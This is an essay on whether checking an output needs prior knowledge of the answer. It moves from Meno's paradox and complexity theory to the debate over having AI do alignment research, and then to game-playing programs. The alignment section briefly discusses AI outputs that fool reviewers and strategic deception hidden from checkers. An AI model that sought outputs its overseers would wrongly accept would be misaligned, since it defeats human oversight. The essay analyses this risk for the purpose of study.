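# Whether verifying an AI's output requires prior knowledge of the correct answer

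## What a checker can know in advance

People often have to accept or reject a result that they could not have produced themselves. A client signs off an engineer's load calculation, and a patient agrees to an operation based on a scan she cannot read. More and more people also receive answers, computer programs and mathematical proofs from artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are more capable than they are in the subject. Philosophers have long asked what a person must already know to check such a result, and the use of AI has made the question a practical one.

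A checker can sometimes verify a result without having the correct answer to compare it against, as a schoolroom example shows. For some tasks, though, she comes close to needing that answer, and it takes some care to tell which tasks those are.

Suppose a ward manager asks an AI system for next month's nursing rota. The rota is the system's output, as an answer, a proof, a program, a move in a game, a plan or a judgement would be in other cases. The criterion is the condition the output must meet to be correct or good, whether or not anyone has written it down. For a rota, it might be that every shift has enough qualified staff and that nobody works more than four nights running. If the manager writes out her requirements before she looks at the rota, she has a specification. The specification may not match the criterion. She may forget to write down that two of the nurses refuse to work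 together, and then a rota can satisfy everything on her list and still be bad.

Generation means producing an output that meets the criterion, and verification means deciding whether a given output meets it. Building the rota might take the manager an evening, while checking one by reading down the columns might take ten minutes. She does this check without a reference answer, which is an answer she already believes is correct and can compare with the output. A reference answer would not help her much, because many different rotas would meet the criterion.

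### Four positions a checker can be in

Some checkers know the answer. A teacher marking a spelling test does, and her check is a comparison.

Other checkers know the criterion but not the answer. The ward manager is one, and so is anyone who checks two proposed factors of a number by multiplying them.

A checker may also recognise a good result but be unable to say what makes it good. Most people can hear that a sentence in their own language is ungrammatical long before they can name the rule it breaks.

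Some checkers have none of this knowledge. The patient with the scan does not know what it shows, cannot say what a correct reading would have to get right, and could not recognize one by looking. She can only weigh other evidence, such as who read the scan and whether a second doctor agrees.

Which of these positions a person is in depends on the task. A radiologist who can read a scan at a glance may be unable to judge a mechanic's explanation of what is wrong with her car. People also misjudge which position they are in, usually by overestimating what they know.

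Knowing the right criterion is of little use to a checker who lacks access to the facts it refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* quotes an example from Sextus, a Greek sceptic of the late second century CE. Someone who has never met Socrates looks at a picture of him and cannot tell whether it is a good likeness. She knows what a likeness is, but not what Socrates looks like. Sextus wanted to show that the mind cannot compare its sense impressions with the objects behind them, but the example also applies to more ordinary checks.

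### Meno's paradox and the doubled square

The classic argument that nobody can recognise a right answer without already having it comes from Plato's *Meno*, written in about 385 BC. After failing several times to tell Socrates what virtue is, Meno asks how Socrates will inquire into something when he does not know what it is, and which of the things he does not know he will choose to search for (80d–e). He then asks, in Benjamin Jowett's translation, reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3*, "if you find what you want, how will you ever know" that you have found it?

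Socrates turns this into a dilemma: a man has no need to inquire into what he already knows, and he cannot inquire into what he does not know, because he does not know what he is looking for.

The dilemma leaves out Meno's last question. The philosopher Gail Fine includes it, according to a review of her 2014 book *The Possibility of Inquiry* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She distinguishes a Targeting Objection (someone who doesn't know the thing has nothing to aim at) from a Recognition Objection (someone who doesn't already know the thing couldn't realise she had found it). A person who receives an AI's output mainly faces the second problem, because she already has the output but must recognise whether it is correct.

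Socrates replies with a demonstration. He calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never learned geometry, and draws a square with sides of 2 feet. Its area is 2 × 2 = 4 square feet. He asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice that area, 8 square feet, would be.

The boy answers that the side must be double too, 4 feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that it holds four copies of the original, so its area is 4 × 4 = 16 instead of 8. Since 8 lies between 4 and 16, the side must lie between 2 and 4, and the boy tries 3. But 3 × 3 = 9. Socrates tells him that he may point to the line if he would rather not calculate its length, and the boy admits that he does not know. Pointing would avoid a real difficulty, because the length is √8, about 2.83, and the boy could never have given it exactly as a whole number or a fraction.

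Socrates now draws three more squares of the original size beside the first, which makes one large square of area 16. He cuts each of the four with a diagonal, so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal halves a square of area 4 and so leaves triangles of area 2. The boy counts four triangles in the tilted square and two in the original:

4 × 2 = 8, and 2 × 2 = 4.

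The tilted square is twice the size of the first, and the boy accepts its side, the diagonal, as the line Socrates wanted.

The boy knew from the beginning that the figure had to have equal sides and an area of 8, and he could count and multiply small numbers. That was enough for him to reject side lengths of 4 and then 3 while he still had no idea what the right line was, and to accept the diagonal once he saw it.

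But it was Socrates who drew the diagonal. He insists throughout that he is only asking questions and teaching nothing, though a reader may well feel that he teaches a good deal through his questions. That is awkward for Plato's purposes, but it makes the case more relevant to verification, because the boy, like the ward manager, has an answer from somebody else that he could not have produced himself. The boy also had the drawing. If Socrates had only told him that the side was the square root of eight, he could have done nothing with that answer.

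A person can check an answer correctly and still understand it poorly. Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are true but have only just stirred in him, as in a dream, and that he would need to be asked the same questions many times and in different forms before he knew the matter as well as anyone.

Plato explains the boy's success as recollection. On this account, the soul is immortal, has lived many times and has seen everything there is, so what people call learning is really remembering. Plato thus accepts Meno's premise that recognition needs earlier knowledge, and places that knowledge in an earlier life. Socrates says that he is not altogether confident of some of this story, but that he would fight for the belief that people are better and braver if they think they ought to inquire.

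Fine answers the paradox without appealing to earlier lives. She argues that the dilemma works only if not knowing a thing means having no information about it at all. A man with no information about where his friend lives could walk past the house and never realise it. But someone can lack knowledge and still have a good deal of information, especially on Plato's demanding view, which counts a true belief as knowledge only when it is tied down by reasoning about the explanation. The boy correctly believed that a square has four equal sides, and on Fine's reading, true beliefs like this are enough for inquiry.

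The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this reply a little too easy. Later in the dialogue, Meno is surprised to hear that true belief guides action as well as knowledge does, and wonders why people value knowledge more. He therefore seems to have distinguished the two all along, and Plato can hardly have thought that pointing out the difference would settle the matter. This is a fair objection about Plato, but it does little to weaken the reply, which depends on whether true belief is enough.

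In *All You Wanted to Know About Plato on Meno's Paradox*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Fine discusses Lesley Brown's distinction between two versions of the idea that inquiry needs foreknowledge. The "matching" version requires an inquirer to already know the very thing she is inquiring into, while the "stepping stone" version requires her to know something else that bears on it. Applied to checking, requiring the checker to have the answer is a matching requirement, and requiring her to have the criterion is a stepping-stone one. Fine thinks even the stepping stone need not be knowledge, since true beliefs, or perhaps roughly accurate ones, are enough.

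Roughly accurate beliefs seem to be enough for starting an inquiry, but they are riskier for giving a verdict. If a ward manager thinks the legal limit is five night shifts in a row when it is four, she will approve some unlawful rotas, and her check won't reveal the mistake.

The square is also an easier case than the one Meno raised. He was asking about virtue, where the criterion itself is missing. Shortly before the paradox, Socrates had brought him to agree that nobody can know a part of virtue, such as justice, without knowing what virtue is. If so, the two men cannot test a proposed definition against examples, because they cannot claim to know any. Fine answers that they do have some true beliefs to work from: that virtue is good and beneficial, and that certain people and actions are virtuous. Perhaps they do, but they would need some way to tell which of their beliefs are true,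 a difficulty the boy with the square never faced.

### When the criterion itself is in doubt

Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and it comes from Sextus Empiricus. His *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* sets out several ways a sceptic can bring an opponent to suspend judgement, and three of them together challenge any standard the opponent uses to settle a dispute. The sceptic asks what supports the standard. If the opponent offers a further standard, that one needs support too, and so on without end. If he simply assumes a standard, his rival may assume the opposite with equal right. If he defends the standard by pointing to the good verdicts it gives, he argues in a circle, because he needed the standard to show that the verdicts were good.

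Sextus also suspends judgement on whether there are standards of truth, since denying them, he says, would be dogmatic.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm did most to bring the problem back into modern discussion. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) borrows an example from Descartes. Someone can sort good apples from bad because she knows how good apples look, feel and taste. Someone who wants to sort her beliefs in the same way has no agreed method, and since some methods are bad, she must first sort the methods. Chisholm reduces the problem to two questions: what do we know, and how are we to decide, in any particular case, whether we know? Each question seems to need the other answered first, and the sceptic concludes that nobody can answer either.

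Methodists, as Chisholm calls them, start from a general rule and use it to decide particular cases. His examples are John Locke and David Hume, who accepted a belief about the world only if it came from sense experience. Chisholm objects that this rule is arbitrary, since Locke never explained how he arrived at it. He also objects that Hume's version rejects good beliefs along with bad ones, because under it nobody can know that there are trees or houses.

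Particularists start from cases. They assume they already know some things, for instance that this is a hand, and fit their rules to those. Chisholm sides with them but admits that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question." His argument for particularism is that we do, after all, know many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* objects that this repeats the particularist's assumption without defending it, which is hard to deny. The entry also describes later attempts to avoid choosing a fixed starting point by revising cases and rules against each other until they fit. It mentions a moral version of the problem too, about which actions are right and what makes them so.

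A particularist starts out able to recognise good results and works towards a criterion she can state, while a methodist starts with the criterion. The sceptic thinks everyone is in the position of the patient with the scan.

Much everyday checking avoids this problem. Nobody in the *Meno* disputes what "twice the area" means, and a ward manager can count nights without a theory of knowledge. The problem becomes serious when two people apply different criteria to the same output, reach opposite verdicts, and cannot agree on any case. When people agree on some cases, they usually test against those first, as Chisholm recommends. For example, they put a bag of known weight on a new kitchen scale before trusting it. They need to know some answers in advance, but not the answer to the case they will check later, and they have to hope that new cases resemble the old ones.

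Developers of AI systems cannot leave this question open, because training and oversight both depend on scoring outputs. In one common form of training, a scorer rates the model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scorer may be a program that applies a fixed rule, such as whether code passes a set of tests, which is methodism in Chisholm's sense. Or people may compare outputs and say which they prefer, and developers then train a second model to predict those preferences and do the scoring. This is closer to particularism, because people judge individual cases first and the rule is derived from their judgments. In both arrangements, a wrong criterion does far more harm than it does on the ward, where it spoils a month's rota. Training pushes the model towards whatever the scorer accepts, including errors, and people who later oversee the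 model by the same criterion will accept those errors too.

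## Checking an answer against a stated condition

A ward manager who has written out her requirements can check a rota she did not draw up. Arithmetic is a clearer example, because nobody disputes the criterion and anyone can count the steps.

Take the number 8051, and ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give it. The plainest method is trial division, which means dividing by one prime after another. Dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 1 and 1, so none of those will do. The search goes on until 83, the 23rd prime, divides 8051 exactly and gives 97. Someone who receives the pair 83 and 97 from another person needs only one multiplication:

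83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051.

The checker did not know the factors in advance, and her check works however they were found. A sharp solver might have noticed that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) and gives the factors without any division. The generation-verification gap, the amount by which checking is easier than producing, is close to zero for that solver but large for someone who divides by primes. The gap therefore depends on the methods people know as well as on the task.

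The necessary checks also depend on the wording of the request. If the request had been for prime factors, the checker would have to notice that requirement and also confirm that 83 and 97 are prime, which takes a few more divisions.

The gap between checking an answer and finding it widens with larger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible. Trial division would have to work through more than 10⁹⁹⁶ primes, and the faster methods that exist would also take too long. RSA, an encryption system widely used on the internet, relies on this difference.

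### Certificates and the cost of search

Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory computations need, have a general definition of problems like this. Write x for the problem and w for a proposed solution, and let R(x, w) be the relation that holds when w solves x. In the example, x is 8051 and w is 83, and R(x, w) holds when w is greater than 1, smaller than x and divides x exactly. A yes-or-no question about x, such as whether it has a factor of this kind, belongs to the class NP if there is a relation R for which:

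1. the answer is yes exactly when some w makes R(x, w) true;
2. the length of that w is at most polynomial in the length of x, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of that length;
3. a computer can test R(x, w) in polynomial time, so that the number of steps is limited in the same way.

Theorists call w a certificate because it is the extra information that lets a checker confirm a yes answer quickly. "Length" here means the number of digits. When two numbers are multiplied by the school method, doubling the number of digits in both roughly quadruples the steps, which is polynomial growth. In trial division, every two digits added to x make the range of possible divisors ten times as long, which is exponential growth.

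Anyone with a checker of this kind can also use it to find an answer, by listing every string short enough to be a certificate and testing them one at a time. If a solution exists, the checker will eventually accept a string, and if it rejects the whole list, there is no solution. In principle, then, a complete test for the answer already determines what the answer is, and the only obstacle to finding it is the time the search takes. Certificates of up to 20 binary digits give about two million candidates, but with up to 300 digits there are more candidates than atoms in the observable universe.

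The list of candidates has to include the answer. The boy in the *Meno* was searching among whole numbers, so he would never have found √8, however long he searched.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If so, any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be solved without exhaustive search. The question is still open, though most researchers expect the answer to be no. A proof either way might be of limited use to someone checking answers in practice. If P equals NP, the methods that come with the proof could be polynomial but still too slow to use. A proof that they differ would guarantee only that some problems have hard instances, not that any particular instance is hard.

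### Claims that no solution exists

A certificate supports the claim that a solution exists, but the AI system might instead tell the ward manager that no rota can meet all her requirements. The reason may be short, for instance that Sunday nights need twelve qualified nurses and she employs eleven. But if the requirements conflict only in combination, the only available argument may be a long account of how every possible rota fails. Nobody has found a kind of short certificate that works for all such claims, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

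Factoring is an exception. Someone who claims that 8051 has no factor between 1 and 83 can support the claim by giving the number's complete factorisation, because each whole number breaks down into primes in only one way.

One input that breaks into a program is enough to show that the program has a security hole. Showing that it has no holes is harder, because that claim covers every possible input and testing any one of them proves very little. Many of the things people most want to know about an AI's work are also claims about every case, for example that a plan has no harmful side effects.

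### A program that is easy to write and hard to check

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a counterexample to the idea that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. His condition is that a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that prints the number 1 and stops will do. But no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

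An article in Scientific American gives a proof by contradiction. If such a procedure, H, existed, someone could write a program P that contains H and is N bits long. P goes through every program of up to 100 × N bits, uses H to discard the ones that never halt, runs the rest and collects their outputs. It then prints the smallest positive whole number not among those outputs, and halts. No program of up to 100 × N bits can print that number. But P prints it and is only N bits long, so H cannot exist.

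Wentworth concludes that thinking a lot about P versus NP gives people the misleading intuition that checking is generally easier than generating. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The usual belief that P does not equal NP therefore supports only the much less impressive claim, he says, that checking is easier than generating among problems where checking is easy.

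Wentworth is right about the definition, but the halting example compares two tasks of very different scope. The writer can choose which program to write, while the checker must handle every program anyone could write. One reply to Wentworth compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can safely meet that condition by making a twelve-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very fine instruments, but the judge could ask for a taller pile instead.

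A fairer version of the task asks for a program together with a proof that it halts, and lets the checker send back anything she cannot follow. The writer will then choose a simple program, such as a loop that starts a counter at 10, subtracts 1 each time round and stops at 0. Pointing to the counter is enough to show that this loop halts. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato make a related comparison between finding true statements about what a program does and checking statements that someone else supplies. Finding them is harder in their formal model.

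Every program that halts has a kind of certificate, which is the number of steps it takes. If the writer says 500, the checker can run the program for 500 steps and see whether it halts. Halting falls outside NP because this number can be far too large for the checker to run that many steps, and no computable formula gives an upper limit on it in advance.

The proof above rules out only a method that works for all programs, and the checker needs a method only for the program in front of her. The counterexample matters in practice only if some outputs are easier to produce than to confirm.

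Sometimes the writer of an answer knows that it meets the stated condition, but a checker can't confirm it. Anyone who multiplies two large primes knows that the result has exactly two prime factors, but a person who sees only the result has no practical way to confirm this, and the writer may not reveal the primes. A writer who wants to deceive can do more harm by looking for outputs that this particular checker will wrongly accept. Sending work back is a good defence when the checker is unsure, but it doesn't help when she is wrongly convinced that the output is correct.

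### Whether people can check an AI's research

The argument about checking has become most heated over alignment research, which several researchers hope to give to AI systems. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) says that some alignment problems may have no solution simple enough for people to think of in the time available, so he would like AI to do the research while people evaluate it. This requires evaluation to be easier than generation, which he thinks is true in a great many fields. Besides NP, he mentions sport, where spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, and smartphones, which people can choose between without being able to build one.

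Leike concedes some exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature. A member of the audience replied that anyone can verify a digital signature, but nobody can easily produce one without the secret key. Cryptographers designed them to have this property. Asked about the wider world, Leike also doubted whether people have a good way of judging economic policy. He claims that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce.

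Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, put it more strongly. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could verify an AI's contributions to alignment. Christiano appeals to experience in research and development, where he finds verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain," though he adds that his main hopes for alignment do not depend on this. Asked for examples, he named a quantum computer, which is far easier to test than to build, and general relativity, which is far easier to compare with known phenomena than to invent. He also thinks software is easier to verify than to write, provided the checker can use the program, get clear explanations and have the programmer write good tests. These conditions are demanding, because the explanations and tests serve as a certificate and somebody has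 to make sure that they are good.

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. No drawing could meet this request, and the client doesn't know enough to see why. Wentworth thinks that people who outsource work they couldn't do themselves are usually in the client's position, and that their own ignorance limits the result more than the expert's ability does. They also often don't notice that anything has gone wrong, so they can't correct the problem by trying again.

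Wentworth gives an example in which somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. The model only continues the text in a way that resembles what it has seen on the internet. A colleague inspects its internal workings and finds no sign of an intention to deceive, so their boss decides to trust the answer. The inspection may have been accurate, but nobody had asked whether the answer had anything to do with what would really happen. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this. His remedy is for the client to learn more about the subject, since even partial understanding helps.

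Wentworth (2024) later extended the argument to ordinary shopping in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He says that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers miss these flaws, sellers have no reason to spend money on removing them.

Several commenters replied that Wentworth's argument that checking isn't easy doesn't address Christiano's claim, which was that checking is easier than making. Someone can sit on a chair and find it comfortable without knowing how to build one. The shopping examples would count against Christiano only if making a better fridge from scratch were easier than noticing what is wrong with the one in the shop, which is hard to believe. Another commenter objected that Christiano does not think verification is easy in general, and that he regards judging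 job candidates, for example, as hard.

This seems right as a defence of the comparison. But a person who relies on a chair needs it to hold her, and it doesn't help her that building one would have been harder. Wentworth makes a similar argument in reply to his critics. He says people cannot safely leave alignment to AI if even one property of an AI system is both necessary for human survival and hard to verify, however easily they can check everything else. One candidate he gives is whether the system is strategically deceiving them.

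Leike thinks a strong claim, that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones or at least never accept a bad one, is unlikely to be true. He is fairly optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what error rate is acceptable in a checker. A reviewer who misses one error in ten may still be useful to a journal, but is not good enough if each missed error could be a catastrophe.

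The comparison with NP also fails for choosing a fridge. In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth argued that the problem lies outside NP because he could not write down a test that a fridge passes only if it is the best one for his own long-term values. Even a mathematical proof that it was the best would not help him, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about those values were right. A commenter answered that choosing a fridge is not a computational problem at all. For a hard computational problem, such as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula, anyone can describe a method that would work given enough time, but nobody can describe one for choosing a fridge. The commenter's description is better, and it strengthens Wentworth's point, because enough computing power can complete a long search but cannot supply a specification that nobody has written.

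In another of Wentworth's examples, a worker knows the criterion but lacks the facts needed to apply it. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that they get only one chance to launch, and it fails. The worker who made the backup yellow connector knows what his part had to do, but he cannot tell whether it did so. He is in much the same position as the viewer in Sextus who has never met Socrates.

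A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post discussing Leike's proposal, argues that developers who try to get such research from an AI by optimising for strategies that look promising to a reviewer will also reward strategies that fool the reviewer. Others replied that human researchers also write to persuade reviewers, and most of what they write is not empty persuasion. This reply is weaker than it looks because, as Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, people rarely judge a colleague's work by the output alone. They also have evidence about the process behind it, including good reason to think that the colleague was trying to get things right. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, in which case reviewers have to rely more on checking the output.

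In a comment on Wentworth's 2023 essay, a reviewer gave another argument for the easier-to-check principle. If the principle were mostly false, the reviewer wrote, somebody who fully solved alignment could convince others no better than somebody with a wrong solution could. The reviewer does not think we live in such a strange world. That may be right, but persuasion works much better in some fields than in others. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error rate. Ordinary science can settle disputes with experiments and often mathematics. Conceptual research, in which he includes philosophy and some alignment work, has little besides thinking and arguing, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement there. He is therefore fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research, and hopes this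 will help people evaluate the rest.

This division seems to me more useful than either general claim, but neither it nor experience so far can settle how much of the important work is conceptual. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike as saying that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

### Wei's verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls these two claims "verifier's law". He reasons that anything that can verify solutions can also supply the scores that training needs.

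Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable in this sense. They do not all require a specification.

| Condition | What it means | Does it presuppose a specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | No, but it presupposes a shared criterion |
| Fast to verify | A check takes seconds | No; a person may recognise a good result at a glance |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at once | Usually, because a program needs an explicit rule or an answer key; a model trained on human verdicts is the exception |
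| Low noise | The verdict closely follows the quality of the solution | No, but it presupposes a criterion separate from the verdict |
| Continuous reward | The check can rank solutions from better to worse | No, but the criterion must come in degrees |

The conditions about truth and noise matter most, and they are also the ones developers are most likely to take for granted. A program can score a million outputs an hour even if no one has decided what a good output is. To find out whether its scores are noisy, someone has to judge at least some of the outputs another way.

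Wei thinks checking an answer can be as hard as producing it, or harder. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it did. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. He also points out that preparation can make checking easier, for example when someone writes thorough test cases for a programming problem before any solutions come in. The test writer then does the verification work in advance, and every later check depends on the quality of the tests.

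One of Wei's examples of easy checking is more doubtful. He says a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see whether photographs load, but she can't see whether strangers are able to read her private messages, and she may not think to ask. Wentworth describes the same problem with household goods. It suggests that a task can appear to meet Wei's conditions because the checker has overlooked requirements she would want to include.

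Wei's main evidence for the law is that most benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved most of them. This supports only the half of the law about tasks that are easy to verify. He also says it is hard for a benchmark to become popular without meeting the first four conditions, so popular benchmarks can't show how AI does on tasks that are hard to check. Without a good check, it is also difficult to know whether an AI has succeeded at all.

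Factoring meets the first four conditions about as well as any task could, but it fails the fifth and remains impractical for Cook's numbers. When factoring 8051, a guess of 82 is no more useful than a guess of 12, because neither divides it and the check doesn't show that 82 is close to a factor, 83. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems to get a graded score. That score can show that a method is improving, but it can't guide a search for the factors of one particular number.

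His best example of a task that meets all five conditions comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the better ones. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can quickly confirm that a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so it can rank any two arrangements. This check cannot show that an arrangement is the smallest possible, because that is a claim about every arrangement, including those nobody has tried. AlphaEvolve can therefore keep finding better arrangements without being given the best one, and its users can be sure of each improvement without knowing how much more is possible.

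## Games with a known winning condition and unknown best moves

Someone who knows only the rules of chess can tell who won a game between two programs that would both beat her easily. To confirm a checkmate, she checks that the losing king is under attack and tries every possible move to see whether any ends the attack. Checking who won a game of Go requires counting. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and under Chinese rules each side gets a point for every intersection it occupies or encloses.

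Someone who knows the rules of a game can tell who won and catch an illegal move. But if a program's owner claims that its 23rd move was the best on the board, she can't confirm that from the final score. The opponent may have missed the right reply, or the program may have won despite the move.

### Why a best move rarely has a short proof

The rules of chess imply an exact definition of a best move. A checkmated player has lost, and the results of earlier positions follow by working backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one legal move leaves the opponent in a lost position, lost if every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position, and drawn otherwise. A move is best if no other move leads to a better result against perfect play. A beginner can understand this criterion but usually has no practical way to apply it.

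A single number is enough to prove that 8051 is composite, but a proof that a position is won has to contain an answer to every reply the opponent could make, then to every reply after that. If the opponent always has 30 legal moves, a plan that covers the next five replies contains 30⁵ lines of play, or 24.3 million. The proof can be short when the win is close. At 30 replies per move, a forced mate in two moves needs only 30 lines, and a patient beginner could check them all.

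Complexity theorists study how this work grows by extending chess and Go to boards of any size. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether a player can force a win in this generalised chess is complete for EXPTIME, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. A problem is complete for EXPTIME if it belongs to the class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. J. M. Robson published the same result for Go under Japanese rules in 1983.

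Some problems in EXPTIME provably need more than polynomial time, so no polynomial-time method can play generalised chess perfectly, whether or not P equals NP. If every won position had a certificate that a computer could check in polynomial time, every problem in EXPTIME would have such certificates too, and EXPTIME would equal NP. Nobody has ruled this out, but few theorists expect it.

These theorems describe how difficulty grows, so strictly they imply nothing about a single 8 × 8 or 19 × 19 board. Perfect play on a full-sized Go board is hard to compute because there are about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Chess players have tables of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces. For Go, Husna and Müller (2024) note that exact solvers exist only for small boards and for endgame puzzles with a special structure. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, has computed opening books that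 may be close to perfect on a 7 × 7 board, but 9 × 9 remains much harder.

### Strong play with many mistakes

Mathematicians can prove who should win some games without finding a winning move. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it, along with every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses.

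The first player can force a win on any grid with more than one square. Suppose instead that the second player could always win. If the first player began by taking only the bottom-right corner, the second player would have a winning reply. But that reply would remove the corner anyway, so the first player could have opened with it and left the same position, which contradicts the supposition. The proof does not show what the winning move is, and mathematicians have found it hard to describe such moves in general.

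Computers have solved Connect Four and can solve Chomp on moderate boards, so researchers can compare a program's moves in either game with perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained programs with DeepMind's AlphaZero method, in which a program is given only the rules and learns by playing against itself. They compared the programs' moves with an exact solver's. In Connect Four, 79% of the moves were among the solver's best, but all 60 games contained at least one mistake, and the first usually came within the opening moves. On a 10 × 11 Chomp board, only 47% of moves matched.

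The Connect Four standard is strict because the solver ranks quicker wins higher, so a move that only delays a win counts as a mistake. But the program also made moves that gave up winning positions. Kong and colleagues still regard its play as strong. A spectator without a solver could not have listed all the program's errors, although she might have found a few by other means, such as checking whether its evaluations were consistent with each other.

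### Elo ratings and repeated games

Since nobody can prove that a chess program's moves are best, people judge the program by its results. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which the Hungarian-American physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

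where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. For d = 400 the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and for d = 200 about 0.76.

After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores, a calculation that requires no understanding of the moves. If the largest possible change is 32 points, a player rated 400 points above their opponent gains about 3 points by winning and loses about 29 by losing.

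One game is weak evidence of which player is stronger, since a player rated 200 points lower will win roughly one game in four if there are no draws. Over 100 such games, the stronger player should win about 76. Two equal players would average 50 wins each, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so a score of 76 is more than five standard deviations above that average. Small differences take many more games to detect. A 10-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.514, and it takes nearly 5,000 games for that advantage to reach twice the standard deviation. Two programs can play that many, but the games have to differ, because repeats of the same game add no evidence.

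A match in July 2026 shows how easily people can read too much into a correct result. Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's leading Go player, lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits his two-stone handicap. Lantz's *go lives* calls this a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start. It was worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). Shin also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

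Anyone can check that Shin won, but the result supports a claim about strength only on those terms. Even then, the evidence is weak, because a player with a 25% chance of winning each game would still win at least two games out of three about 16% of the time.

### Move 37

The most famous case of people misjudging a program's move comes from an earlier match in Seoul. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by playing against itself.

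On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to a white one, on the side towards the centre. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally play it on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which conventional theory considered too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence in the centre. Lee took an unusually long time to reply.

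A participant in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* recalls that the commentators first suspected a misclick, then said they didn't understand the move, then said it was known to be bad, and finally came to approve of it. The participant adds that a commentator's judgment is normally treated as final because nobody stronger is present to correct it. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the match, called the move "creative" and "unique".

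*The move that taught a machine to dream*, a personal web page, gives the move a probability of 1 in 10,000 under a model of human play. The page places the stone at the wrong point on the board, so it is a poor source for the number. The figure estimates how likely a human was to choose the move, and a very unlikely move can be brilliant or terrible. AlphaGo separately estimated its chance of winning. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said this estimate was already high by the middle of the game, when professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead.

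Lee resigned after 211 moves, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1. The win showed that move 37 had not lost AlphaGo the game, but that move was one of 106 that AlphaGo made. An Younggil, another professional, called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. If he was right, AlphaGo might have won with an ordinary move instead of move 37, or even a slightly bad one.

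To get better evidence about the move, someone could have strong programs play thousands of games from the same position with it and thousands with an alternative. The results would show which move worked better for those programs, but not which move was best. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later program, would have made one exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. This is some evidence for the move because KataGo is very strong, but KataGo also learned by self-play and could misjudge the same positions as AlphaGo.

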